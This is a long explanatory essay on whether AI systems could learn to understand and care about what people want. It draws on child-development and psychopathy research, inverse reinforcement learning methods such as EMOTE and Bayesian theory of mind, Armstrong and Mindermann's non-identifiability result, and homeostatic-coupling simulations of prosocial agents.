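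Some researchers thought they had found the beginnings of moral judgement much earlier than this. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. This was hard to reconcile with the broccoli experiment. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) noted that studies of helping and desires suggested conflicting accounts of development, because children apparently began to understand desires only between the ages of one and two, while much younger infants were sensitive to some aspects of helping.

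The conflict now looks less serious, because the early preference for helpers has not held up well. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* describes an attempt by 37 laboratories on five continents to repeat the hill experiment. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of the 567 included in the analysis, about 49% chose the helper. Another team, with detailed advice from Hamlin, showed animated videos to 32 children aged 14 to 16 months, and exactly half reached for the helper. A preference that nearly every baby showed in 2007 should have been detectable among 567 infants, even though videos may not hold babies' attention as well as wooden puppets do and the large study excluded almost half its infants. For now, a liking for helpers is a poor candidate for a component that humans have from the start.

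### Concern comes early

It is more plausible that responses to other people's feelings come early. The psychologist Martin Hoffman described these responses as developing in stages. Newborns cry when they hear another baby cry, apparently without much sense of whose distress it is. Towards the end of the first year, a baby who sees another child fall over may bury her head in her own mother's lap. In the second year she tries to help, but she offers what she would find comforting, and may fetch her own mother for a crying friend whose mother is standing nearby. Later she begins to see that her friend's feelings and needs differ from her own. Older children can also feel for someone because of their wider situation, such as poverty or a long illness, even if that person seems cheerful at the moment.

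Repacholi and Gopnik mention the same self-centred comforting, such as a toddler offering their own favourite toy to someone who is crying. This resembles the mistake with the crackers and Hewson's working assumption that other people find the same things rewarding as the system does. Children seem to start with roughly that assumption.

More recent observations suggest that Hoffman underestimated infants' empathy in the first year. In a study published in 2011, Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler watched 37 infants between the ages of 8 and 16 months as someone near them showed distress, for instance when the infant's mother pretended to have hurt herself. Even before their first birthday, many infants looked concerned and seemed to be trying to work out what was wrong. They seldom became upset themselves, although Hoffman's account predicts that they would. Attempts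 to help were rare in the first year and became much more common in the second. Some of what the researchers scored as concern may have been curiosity, since a worried look on an eight-month-old's face is hard to interpret.

Even so, children respond to others' feelings well before they pass any test of understanding others' desires. Hewson puts both abilities in the last of his five stages. The evidence from children fits better with Cannell's suspicion that people begin with rough social instincts and use them to learn more accurate empathy. A toddler who brings someone the wrong toy already has some motive to comfort them, but still needs to learn what they want.

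### Can people learn to care by association?

Besides relying on rough instincts, people may also come to care about others because other people's happiness often goes along with good things for themselves. For example, when a baby's mother smiles and plays, the baby has a nice time. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a study led by the psychologist Yi Zhang, tests this idea in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults.

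Participants watched a cartoon character go through ordinary ups and downs, like playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene they saw a number rise or fall, representing their own gain or loss. Some participants gained when the character was happy and lost when it was unhappy, and for others this was reversed. People who had gained from the character's happiness later reported more empathy for it in new scenes, even though these scenes no longer earned them anything. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's happy moments. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes choosing the card it would like meant losing points. Those who had gained from its happiness were more likely than the others to choose that card anyway, or they hesitated longer before choosing a different one. Wachtel, in *How the Brain Learns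 to Care*, an article from the researchers' university, calls the effect "subtle but meaningful".

These experiments bear on the disagreement between Bostrom and Sotala over whether a learner can acquire new final values. The character's happiness was at first only a sign of money, yet some people later gave up points for it. This resembles Sotala's account of how people come to value things. But the participants were adults who had cared about other people all their lives, so the training may have directed an existing concern at the character. Some of the difference between the groups may also have come from people learning to dislike the character's happiness rather than to enjoy it. And losing points in an online experiment is a small sacrifice. Such associations usually fade if the reward is absent for long enough, whereas a parent's love for a child doesn't depend on regular rewards.

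If association does produce caring, the researchers expect it to do so more easily in families and teams, where people tend to do well together, than in competitive settings, where one person's gain is another's loss. A learner that usually gained when other people were disappointed could develop something closer to spite.

### Understanding without caring

Psychopathy offers a test of whether understanding people and caring about them are separate parts, because people with it often manipulate others skilfully and feel little remorse. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues gave 25 people with psychopathy and 25 without it short stories in which characters lied, bluffed or said things they didn't mean, and asked them to explain why. The two groups did equally well. The following year his team measured how much prisoners sweated, a sign of emotional arousal, as they looked at pictures. The 18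 psychopathic prisoners reacted less than 18 others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures, so they did not lack emotion in general, or at least not fear.

Comparing psychopathy with autism gives stronger evidence that understanding others and caring about them are separate abilities. Psychopathy alone might show only that concern is harder than understanding and so is impaired first. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including some with psychopathic tendencies and some with autism. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but cared less about how victims of aggression felt. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what others were thinking but cared roughly as much about victims as other boys did. Each ability can therefore be weak while the other is roughly intact.

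Understanding other people isn't entirely separate from caring about them. In 2018 Lindsay Drayton and colleagues had 106 male prisoners count the dots in a picture of a room, where a cartoon figure sometimes saw fewer dots than they did. Most people count more slowly when that happens, even though the figure's view doesn't affect the answer. The more psychopathic prisoners slowed down less, yet they could take the figure's point of view when asked. So they had the ability but were less likely to use it automatically. Someone who doesn't care what others feel has less reason to keep track of it, and over a lifetime this might leave gaps in what they know about people.

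People with psychopathy grow up around other people, and many learn to read them well without coming to care about them. This matters for any plan that teaches a system to understand people first and hopes that concern will follow. The condition also shows that affective responses are not necessary for passing tests of theory of mind, although they may help. None of this shows how to produce concern in a system, but it does suggest that more training in theory of mind is unlikely to do so.

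### Does one step lead to the next?

Children usually understand desires before beliefs, but that doesn't mean they need the first to learn the second, just as they don't need to walk to learn to read. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) notes that psychologists generally accept the steps in Wellman and Liu's scale but are still unsure whether each one is necessary for the next. *Desires and beliefs* (2025) goes further and treats the scale as evidence that early achievements help children reach more complex ones. But the scale records only which tasks children pass, so it would look much the same if memory, language and self-control were improving steadily and the later tasks simply demanded more of them. For example, to understand that someone is wrong about where a ball is, a child has to set aside what she knows herself, which she doesn't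 have to do to understand that someone wants broccoli.

Changing what a child experiences is a better way to look for causes. *Learning to reason about desires* describes an attempt to speed up the change that Repacholi and Gopnik saw between 14 and 18 months. The researchers showed infants two adults who liked either the same things or different things. Infants who had seen the adults differ were better afterwards at giving an experimenter the food she preferred. A few well-chosen examples seem to make a difference, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach this step. But the experiment doesn't show that the infants had to master an earlier stage before they could learn from the examples.

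Deaf children with hearing parents go through Wellman and Liu's steps in the usual order, but many have reached the later ones only in adolescence, because they missed years of everyday talk about what people think and feel. (The delay is shrinking as more of them receive cochlear implants early.) So conversation helps children progress a great deal, and a designer who copied the order without the conversation might gain very little.

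Caregivers influence children's motivation to help as well as their understanding of other people. Researchers have found that toddlers' understanding of others is a weaker predictor of how much they help and share when their parents work harder to encourage this behavior. These parents may get a child to share before she has much idea why anyone would want her to.

Children also start these lessons with much that a machine would lack unless someone built it in. A toddler who assumes that everyone likes crackers is often right, because other people's tongues and stomachs are much like hers. She dislikes pain and wants company before anyone teaches her to. These built-in traits are relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to raising an AI like a child. British and Ugandan mothers took different approaches, and infants in both groups helped, but all of those infants had these human traits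 to begin with.

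## Can a machine learn what someone wants?

The toddlers who handed over broccoli had an easy task in some ways. They could already tell people from objects, the experimenter showed what she liked through her facial expressions, and there were only two foods. A machine has to find the agents in its surroundings, work out what they want from behaviour that includes mistakes, and predict what they would want in situations where nobody has observed them.

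### Finding the agents

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a record of who did what. Kuhn and colleagues want a system that doesn't need one, which is hard because any physical event, even an apple falling off a table, could in principle be an agent's action. They borrow from simulation theory, the view in cognitive science that people understand others by applying their own decision-making to the other person's situation. Similarly, a machine that is itself an agent could check whether some part of its surroundings behaves like a variant of itself.

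Their system contains three neural networks. An encoder turns what the system observes into an internal description of the world. A transition model predicts how each possible action would change that world. The third network learns to estimate the value of the resulting state. Kuhn and colleagues first trained an agent with these networks to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. They then copied its networks into an observing system and penalised the observer for drifting far from the copied settings. The observer watched a second agent, the one heading for the edge, alongside the wandering decoy.

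At each moment the observer supposes that some agent is looking at the scene. It estimates how much this agent would value the result of each action, turns the estimates into probabilities, and predicts the next state by combining the possible results:

p(s′ | s) = Σᵢ P(aᵢ) q(s′ | s, aᵢ)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, P(aᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes action aᵢ, and q is the transition model's prediction of what that action leads to. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and what happens. The observer can predict an agent heading for the edge once it gives a higher value to states near the edge, but no change in the values lets it predict a random walk.

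To test the observer, Kuhn and colleagues let it play the edge game using the values it had inferred. Over five runs, it did far better than random movement after 35 episodes and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. It could hardly have done this without separating the agent from the decoy, although it never labelled anything as an agent.

This result is modest because a random walk is about the easiest thing to tell apart from an agent. The experiment included nothing like a ball rolling downhill, which also heads steadily for an edge but isn't an agent. The researchers also didn't run the observer without the borrowed networks, so it is unclear how much its experience of being an agent helped. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a borrowed agent very similar to the one the observer had to recognise, and that the observer could see the whole grid. A person differs from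 an AI system much more than one grid agent differs from another.

In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) also have a learner use itself as a model for others, but they tell it which things are agents and ask it to infer those agents' rewards. Their example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. She can make sense of another person's pleasure in eating liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate.

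In their games, the learner collects red pellets on a grid and another agent collects pellets of a different colour. An "imagination network" takes the scene as the other agent sees it and changes it as little as possible, until the learner would make the same move as the other agent. If the other agent turns left towards one of its own pellets, for instance, painting that pellet red would do. The learner checks how much it would value the move in the repainted scene and takes this as the other agent's value, Q. It then works back to the other agent's reward:

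R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

The reward for an action is the total value expected from it, minus the value still to come from the best next action. As in Hewson's formula, γ makes later rewards count for less.

Inverse reinforcement learning normally allows many explanations of an agent's behaviour, but this method gives one. For example, an agent that walks from A to B might like B or just dislike A. EMOTE chooses between such explanations by assuming that for everything the other agent cares about, there is something else the learner cares about to a similar degree. In a game with three agents, it consistently inferred that the other two liked their own pellets, which two of the three older methods failed to do. The better inferences made little difference to behaviour. When the researchers rewarded the learner for considering the others, it ate an average of 1.75 or 1.88 of one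 agent's pellets, depending on the version of EMOTE, compared with 1.87 under the best older method.

EMOTE can also mistake what an agent wants. In one game, the other agent walked towards a door with a button in front of it and a pellet behind it. The imagination network sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets, as if the agent had wanted the button. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly if the other agent's goals are more varied than the learner's, or of a different kind. For example, a learner that had only wanted pellets would have nothing in its experience to compare with a man's visits to his wife's grave.

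### Inferring desires from actions

Once a system has found an agent, it can't infer the agent's desires from its actions alone, because actions also depend on beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may only want to return it in the night drop box. An observer therefore has to infer his beliefs and desires together.

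Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides a way to do this. De Font-Reaulx's shopper, whom he calls Ben, has taken a can of anchovies from the shelf. Suppose an observer who knows Ben a little starts with a probability of 0.1 that he wants anchovies and 0.9 that he wants tuna. Suppose also that Ben has a 0.05 chance of misreading a can and taking the wrong one. The probability that he wants anchovies is then

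(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

The top line is the probability that Ben wants anchovies and reads the can correctly. The bottom line adds the probability that he wants tuna and misreads it. If the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies and starts with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1 that he wants them, the result falls to 0.16, and a mistake becomes the more likely explanation. If Ben takes anchovies again the following week, the probability that he wants them rises to about 0.78, as long as his mistakes in different weeks are independent.

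Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, apply the same reasoning to agents that move around and learn from what they see. For a single action, their formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the agent's desires, P what it perceives and S the situation. B stands for its beliefs, which change from B₀ to B₁ when the agent looks around, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Read from right to left, the formula starts with the observer's guess about the agent's beliefs, desires and situation. The observer then works out what the agent could see, how that would change its beliefs, and how likely an agent with those beliefs and desires would be to act as it did.

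In their main experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, which never appears. Across 73 scenes, the researchers measured how well people's ratings correlated with the predictions of their own model and three simpler ones, with 1 being a perfect match.

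| Model | Match on desires | Match on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second model is worse at inferring both desires and beliefs, which is good evidence that people infer the two together. The movement model did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted it to people's answers. It did much worse than the full model in a second experiment, where people used the student's route to work out where unseen food carts must be.

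These figures measure agreement with human guesses, not accuracy, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires. The experiment also avoided the harder problem of interpreting senseless behavior. The researchers left five of their 78 scenes out of this analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires would make the student's route sensible. The full model allows for some error by assuming that agents usually choose the best action and occasionally choose a worse one, more or less at random. But real people also take senseless routes, and many of their mistakes are systematic.

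### Telling desires from mistakes

The calculation about Ben depended on his 0.05 chance of misreading a can. If that chance were 0.2, the first answer would fall from 0.68 to 0.31. Watching him for longer might not show how often he misreads cans, because someone who always wants tuna and always misreads the label will buy the same cans as someone who always wants anchovies.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour, so behaviour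 alone can't rule out any desire. An AI that acts on its best guess could therefore serve the person's real desires very badly. More data wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the pair. By that measure, several absurd accounts of Ben do very well:

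- He wants nothing, and his brain just happens to produce these movements.
- At every moment, he wants to do exactly what he is doing.
- At every moment, he wants to avoid what he is doing, and he always picks the worst option.

A programmer can write down any of these with only a description of Ben's behaviour and a line or two more. The sensible account, in which he has ordinary human desires and failings, is probably longer because it has to give the size of each failing. In one experiment the researchers cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many details like this.

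In another account, Ben wants the opposite of everything he seems to want, and he is as bad at getting what he wants as he seems to be good at it. This account takes only a few more symbols to write than the sensible one, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the sensible one.

The argument about the mirror image is nearly conclusive. The claim that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support mainly by pointing out how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but they would already need to know the right answer to design it.

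People still learn what others want every day, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to get it. They call these *normative assumptions*, and their proof implies that nobody could have learned them from behaviour alone. A system built in stages therefore needs some of them before it can learn what anyone wants. Two examples are EMOTE's assumption that others care about their own things as much as the learner cares about its own, and the toddler's assumption that everyone likes crackers.

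Some of the most useful assumptions may be simple. *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants could tell what someone had wanted from their emotional reaction to the outcome. If Ben opens his can and groans, almost anyone would conclude that he wanted tuna. A groan is also behaviour, so the proof still applies, and in the mirror-image account Ben groans with delight. But "people groan when they don't get what they wanted" is much easier to write down than a catalogue of human biases, and it is usually true. Language models may also learn assumptions like this from text, because people often describe each other as wanting one thing and doing another by mistake.

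### Learning from imperfect people

Much of the recent research makes a specific assumption about how people fall short of ideal decision-making, then works out what a system could learn from them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model a person as having one set of desires but limited foresight, which extends further in some situations than in others. They applied the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of choices on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

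The model also separated desires from actions in a plausible way. It inferred that people crossing the road preferred moving forward to standing still in all ten types of situation the researchers compared, even though people stood still more often in six of them. The model treated standing still as part of how people planned the crossing.

Better predictions don't show that the inferred desires are right, however. A program that copied people's choices, without inferring any desires, predicted even better, at 69% and 79%. The new model also inferred rewards quite similar to those from the standard method, so much of the improvement probably came from a better account of how people plan.

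People may also not yet know what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out which films she likes. They assume at first only that, over time, her average choice becomes as good as always picking her favourite. A system that watches her can then learn her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes everything else. If she ends up watching only thrillers, the system can't tell from her choices whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

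This matters because most decisions involve trade-offs. To choose between a certain comedy and a small chance of a thriller, a system needs to know how much more she would like the thriller. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can learn this if she sometimes chooses films she likes less, but does so less often the less she likes them. The system can then use how often she chooses comedies to work out how much she prefers thrillers. So some kinds of mistakes make a person's desires easier to learn, provided the system knows which kind the person makes.

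It may have no way to find out by watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a system that sees which option a person chooses but not how it turns out. Take a man who chooses between two cafés. The coffee is good 80% of the time at one and 40% at the other. He recognises good coffee only 90% of the time, though, and mistakes bad coffee for good 10% of the time. To him, the cafés seem good 74% and 42% of the time:

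0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42

He will behave exactly like a man with perfect taste whose cafés really are that good. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody could distinguish the two men by their choices alone, however long they watched.

The system can do better if it can intervene and the man has confirmation bias, so he discounts bad experiences at a café he already thinks is good. It could arrange a long run of bad coffees at his favourite café. An unbiased man would eventually go elsewhere, while the biased one would keep coming back. Biechy and colleagues calculate how long the run must be. The test works only if the system already knows how each type of man would behave, so it still needs an assumption about human error. It also requires giving people bad experiences on purpose, which might be acceptable with coffee but not with medical treatment. Letting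 the system see how the coffee turned out would often be better.

Other researchers accept that some uncertainty will remain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a method that uses observations of several imperfect people and keeps every reward function under which none of them does too badly. Someone still has to choose that limit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the field and includes a proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently varied environments can let a system apply what it learned in new ones, even if it never fully identifies the reward function. This is encouraging for ordinary ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even when the observer has seen every environment.

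Companies train language models on feedback in which people say which of several answers they prefer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that people have true preferences behind the ones they express in this feedback, and tries to recover what they would have said without the bias. This assumption is reasonable when someone is tired or in a hurry, but less clearly so when people's answers depend on the order of the questions, because there may then be no settled preference to recover. Armstrong and Mindermann note that question order can affect people's answers even when they are assessing their own values.

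### Extending known desires to new cases

Even a system that had correctly inferred every desire behind a person's actions would have no direct evidence of how they feel about a scorpion in their bedroom if there had never been one there. De Font-Reaulx proposes to solve this value generalization problem by inferring values from other values. In his example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. A standard method might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but a system that identified her actual reason could predict much more about her.

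De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The first term, r(o), is what the person values about the outcome for its own sake. The rest is the difference the outcome makes to other things the person cares about, x₁, x₂ and so on. For each of these,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

where P is the person's own estimate of a probability and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is the expected value if the outcome happens, and the second is the expected value if it doesn't.

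Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 0.3 to 0.1, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake (r = 0). The expected value is −100 × 0.1 = −10 with the vaccination and −100 × 0.3 = −30 without it, so the vaccination is worth −10 − (−30) = +20 to her. If she dislikes needles enough to set r at −5, it is worth +15. If she then learns that she is already immune, vaccination no longer changes her risk, and its value to her is −5.

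A system that had recorded only "Miriam likes vaccinations" would get the last case wrong, and it would not predict that she might also want to avoid a sneezing colleague. EMOTE made the same kind of error with the button. Like Sotala, de Font-Reaulx blames economists' habit of recording what people prefer but not why.

The probabilities in the formula have to describe what an outcome would cause. People who take cough medicine are more likely than others to have a cough, but the medicine doesn't cause the cough. Also, if Miriam wants to avoid flu partly so that she can go to work, then V(flu) already includes the lost work, and adding it separately would count it twice.

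The formula is much less helpful with final values, the things someone values for their own sake. Miriam's reasons have to end in one of these, like the chain from money to feeling good in Petersen's example. This final value is r in the formula, which offers no way to predict it. That doesn't matter much for the scorpion, because nearly everyone hates pain, but it matters more for preserving the tiger, which is on de Font-Reaulx's own list of things people value. Some people would care about tigers even if tigers made no difference to anything else in their lives, and a system couldn't work this out from their views on flu.

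New technology can raise questions about final values too. A company might offer a widow a convincing simulation of her late husband. A system that knew her well could predict how much less lonely she would feel. But she might find the simulation a comfort in itself or a desecration, and two widows who had agreed about everything until then could disagree about this. The formula works best for disasters, which threaten things we already know almost everyone values. De Font-Reaulx has good reason to think a system could infer people's attitudes to most catastrophes, which may be the most important cases for safety. He has less reason to expect this for inventions that people could reasonably love or hate.

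Desires that rest on false beliefs are a different problem, because the formula uses the person's own probabilities. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking will hardly affect his health and would otherwise stop. Suppose he gets +5 from smoking, gives serious illness a value of −1,000, and thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by 0.001, when it really raises it by 0.1. Smoking is then worth 5 − 1 = +4 to him, but it would be worth 5 − 100 = −95 if he knew the real risk. A system could calculate both values, but the formula doesn't determine which one it should act on, and de Font-Reaulx leaves this question open.

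The system would also have to find out whether the smoker was mistaken. He might know the risk and care less about illness than most people do, and his smoking would look the same either way. The system could test this by telling him the facts and seeing whether he stops. But if he kept smoking, that wouldn't prove he cares less about illness, because he might be acting on a craving he would rather not have.

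Inferring values does not give an AI the goal of maximising them. De Font-Reaulx assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI already has that goal. In the three-agent game, the learner left more of the other agents' pellets alone because Senadeera and colleagues had added those agents' inferred rewards to its own.

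## Does knowing how others feel lead an agent to help them?

The learner in the three-agent pellet game had a stake in the others' rewards, so the game can't show whether knowing what they wanted would have been enough to make it hold back. Studies of people can't settle this either, because nobody can remove a person's concern for others without changing anything else about them. In a simulation, researchers can separately control whether an agent sees another's distress and whether it has a stake in that distress, while keeping everything else the same.

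### Agents that get hungry

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made this comparison with agents whose only innate drive is to keep their own bodies in good condition. They built on *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), in which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined rewards as outcomes that meet bodily needs and proved that an animal seeking such rewards also keeps its body stable.

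In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's drive, D, measures how far its body is from its ideal state. Its reward at each step is proportional to the fall in drive:

r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. A meal is rewarding to a hungry agent and worth nothing to one that is already in its ideal state.

The first simulated world imitates an experiment with capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh partition when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the possessor, always has food, while the other, the partner, can only wait. Each is either fed or hungry. At every step the possessor either eats, which leaves it fed, or passes food, which leaves the partner fed. A fed agent that gets no food at that step has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

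Yoshida and Man trained possessors under four conditions, which they named after the two kinds of empathy:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to its own | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

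In the affective and full conditions, the possessor's drive included half of the partner's:

D = D_self + 0.5 D_partner

Over 20 training runs in each condition, only the possessors with this coupling learned to keep both agents alive for long.

### Why the fed agent passes the food

Yoshida and Man define drive as the negative natural logarithm of a state's desirability. Being fed has a desirability of 0.95 and being hungry has a desirability of 0.05, so drive is about 0.05 for a fed agent and 3.00 for a hungry one.

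Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, nothing changes. If it passes the food, the partner becomes fed, but the possessor runs a 10% risk of going hungry. Without coupling, its expected drive is

eat: 0.05

pass: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 ≈ 0.35

Lower is better, so it eats. With coupling, half of the partner's drive comes on top:

eat: 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55

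pass: 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

The coupled possessor now passes the food. Any coupling weight above 0.1 would have been enough for this decision, because passing prevents hunger that the partner would certainly feel, while giving the possessor a 10% chance of the same hunger. If both agents are hungry, the coupled possessor feeds itself first, because eating leaves a combined drive of 1.55 and passing leaves about 3.02.

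The same arithmetic explains why seeing the partner made no difference by itself. Without coupling, the possessor's drive doesn't depend on the partner's energy. Yoshida and Man note that eating is then always the possessor's best choice, and a clearer view of the partner can't change that. The cognitive condition was bound to fail if the training worked, so its failure is weak evidence about empathy in general. Comparing the affective and full conditions is more informative, because it shows that once there is coupling, knowing the partner's state stops the possessor from handing out food that nobody needs.

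"Coupling" also sounds more like a bodily mechanism than it is. Since reward is the fall in drive, adding half of the partner's drive is the same as adding half of the partner's reward:

r = r_self + 0.5 r_partner

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by Yoshida and Man, describes the coupling as a term in the agent's reward function. The designers made the partner's welfare one of the possessor's final values, and the possessor then learned how to serve it. Its motive to help therefore came from the reward function, not from knowing how the partner felt.

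Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, disputes that this kind of coupling is just a bonus for helping. Sanyal, an independent engineer, wrote a small agent by hand, with no learning, that plans ahead and scores each plan only by its own predicted internal state. The partner's distress changes that state before the plan is scored. The agent helped when the coupling was on and stopped when Sanyal switched it off or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy, although the agent's planner and possible actions stayed the same. This is good evidence that the coupling causes the helping. It is weaker evidence that coupling differs from a bonus, because one of the quantities the planner scores is the sum of the agent's own distress and the partner's. Sanyal also concedes that without coupling, information about the partner can't affect the score, so the experiment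 can't show that observation never leads to help in richer systems.

### Fetching food and carrying it

Yoshida and Man repeated their comparison in two larger worlds. In the first, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other end, so the possessor has to fetch the food, carry it to the partner and hand it over. Energy is now a number that falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The ideal level is 0, drive is the square of energy's distance from that level, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1.

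The second world is an open field where both agents can move around, gather food, eat it, or give it away. An agent with energy below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. While both can move, each also has a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of an accident that drops it to that level.

In both worlds, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled. In one sequence from the field, an agent collects a food pellet, returns to its immobile partner and feeds it until it can move again. Agents with coupled drives that couldn't see their partner's energy again helped carelessly. In the row of squares, these possessors fed their partners at all sorts of energy levels, even though too much food is also bad for an agent there. For example, a meal given to a partner with an energy level of 0.1 raises that level to 0.2 and the partner's drive from 0.01 to 0.04.

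The field is the only one of the three worlds where a selfish agent could gain by keeping its partner alive, because the partner might one day rescue it. The selfish agents still failed to help there, but this is weak evidence about whether a selfish agent with more foresight would look after a potential rescuer. The agents discount future rewards by 1% per step, and an agent goes 2,000 steps on average before an accident, so a reward that far away counts for about two billionths of an immediate one.

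### Reading a partner's expression

In these experiments, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's state directly, or added the partner's true drive to the possessor's own. Yoshida and Man then removed this direct access. Instead, each agent displayed an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its energy, much as a face might show hunger. The possessor learned to infer energy from expression by observing its own. Because both agents had the same network, it could then apply what it had learned to its partner's expression. In the coupled conditions, the hunger it inferred was added to its own drive.

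The average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of squares was as follows, for possessors that worked out the partner's energy in this way:

| Ability to read expressions | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342 | 2,147 | 2,812 |
| Untrained | 295 | 1,628 | 1,182 |

A partner that started at the ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the possessors in the cognitive condition probably let their partners starve. Learning to read hunger in the partner's expression did not change the possessors' behavior.

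Training clearly helped in the full condition, but in the affective condition results varied so much between runs that the gain could be due to chance. Untrained possessors also kept their partners alive well past 333 steps if their drives were coupled, which surprised Yoshida and Man. They suspect this is related to energy being a continuous number in this world. Perhaps an untrained network's guesses still vary with the partner's energy, sometimes in the right direction by chance, which would also fit the large differences between runs.

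The method relies on both agents expressing hunger in exactly the same way. Even people can misread expressions that differ from their own. A zoo visitor, for example, can easily mistake a frightened chimpanzee's bared teeth for a grin. An AI system would have more difficulty than the visitor, because it has no face or hunger of its own from which to learn what human expressions mean.

A further problem with calling this caring is that the possessor's drive now depends on what it reads in the partner's expression, so that drive would fall just as much if the partner only looked fed, or if the possessor could stop looking. Neither is possible in the simulated world, so these experiments can't show whether the possessor would still help if it could look away.

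### Judging another's situation by one's own values

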